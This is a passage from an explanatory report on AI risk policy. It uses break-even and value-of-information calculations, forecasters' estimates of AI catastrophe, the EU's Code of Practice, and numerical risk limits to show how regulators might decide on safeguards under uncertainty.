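| 0.0001 to 0.01 percentage points | $100,000 to $10 million | Don't buy it |
| 0.005 to 0.5 percentage points | $5 million to $500 million | The range straddles the line |

Experts could disagree about the probability by a factor of 25 in the top row and still agree to make the purchase, or by a factor of 100 in the second row and still agree to refuse it. In either case, more research into the probability would be useful only if it might move the range across the break-even value.

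In the third row, the analyst has to say more about the range. If it is a 90% interval from a lognormal distribution, the median reduction is exactly 0.05 points, so the safeguard is as likely as not to be worth its cost. But the mean is 0.13 points, worth $133 million a year, so on average the safeguard is worth buying. An analyst who compared only the median with the break-even value would miss this. Knowing the true reduction would save money when the safeguard isn't worth buying. With this distribution, that knowledge is worth about $14 million a year, which is the most anyone should pay for research to get it.

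An official who has a set of probabilities but no view on which is most likely cannot use the mean. She could compare worst cases, as Levi suggested, or look for a cheaper safeguard. One that achieved the same reduction for $4 million a year would be worth buying at every probability in the range.

The method also works for some bitter disagreements. After their eight weeks of argument, the sceptics put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12% and the worried group put it at 20%. Spread evenly over 77 years, that is about 0.0016% and 0.26% a year. Suppose a $50 million safeguard would remove a tenth of the risk, and count the loss as only $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The safeguard would be worth about $160 million a year to the sceptics and $26 billion a year to the worried group, so both should buy it. They might still disagree about whether it would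 remove a tenth of the risk, but that is a narrower question than the probability of catastrophe.

Break-even analysis requires a value for the harm, which can be as uncertain as the probability. If the harm in the first example could be anywhere from $10 billion to $1 trillion, the break-even line could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.005 percentage points. For enormous harms, the line is so low that almost any precaution seems worthwhile. With $100 trillion at stake, a $50 million safeguard needs to lower the annual probability by only one in two million. A risk of one in a billion would not justify the safeguard, but raising the estimate to one in a million to allow for a flawed argument would, so the decision depends on a guess about undiscovered mistakes.

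Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands money by threatening a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this objection is irrelevant to AI because people's probabilities for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of many estimates in the previous section, but not those of the superforecasters who put the risk at or near zero. A more general protection is to compare the safeguard with other uses of the same money and to count any small chance that the safeguard itself causes a disaster.

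### Limits on risk and the EU's code of practice

A regulator can also set a risk limit in advance and require companies to stay below it. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers should assess "systemic" risks from their most advanced models, but lets them choose the limit. In a statement on the website *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe the code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act.

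Companies that sign the code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers, words or a mixture. The code's examples include a score such as "moderate", a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a matrix with ranges of percentages and of damage in euros. A reader could calculate expected harm only from the last of these. A company could satisfy this part of the code with a rating as vague as Anthropic's "low".

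The code requires more detail about uncertainty than about the size of a risk. For each risk, companies generally have to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Including risk estimates in the definitions is optional. Companies must leave a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that understate its abilities, safeguards that fail and the past accuracy of similar assessments. They also have to estimate when their models will reach the next tier and state their assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Before releasing a model, they have to explain why its risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation no longer true.

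Companies' own thresholds are also mostly expressed in words, not numbers. In the Berkeley report on AI-enabled cyber threats mentioned earlier, Jackson, Raman and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of leading developers and found no authoritative set that everyone accepts. Microsoft's threshold refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers with low to medium skill, and Google's to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one. In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise. Companies would set a limit on the risk, use it to work out which abilities are too dangerous, and base most decisions on tests of those abilities, which are easier to measure than the risk.

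Other industries have numerical limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable above about 1 in 5,000 a year. Forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply about a 4% annual chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, which is about 200 times that limit. The comparison is unfair to AI in one respect, because the British limit is for a single industrial site and the forecast covers a technology used worldwide. Anyone setting a limit for AI would have to specify whether it applies to one model, one company or the whole industry. If 20 models each carry an independent risk of 0.05% a year, their combined risk is about 1% a year.

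The rule would also have to specify which summary of an uncertain estimate must be below the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.05% a year, and a company's 90% interval for its model runs from 0.001% to 1%. If the distribution is lognormal, the median is about 0.03%, within the limit. The mean, about 0.29%, is nearly six times the limit, and the top of the interval is 20 times the limit. A regulator who cared about expected harm would use the mean, and one who wanted 95% confidence that the model was safe enough would use the top of the interval. If the rule left the choice open, the company could report the median and pass.
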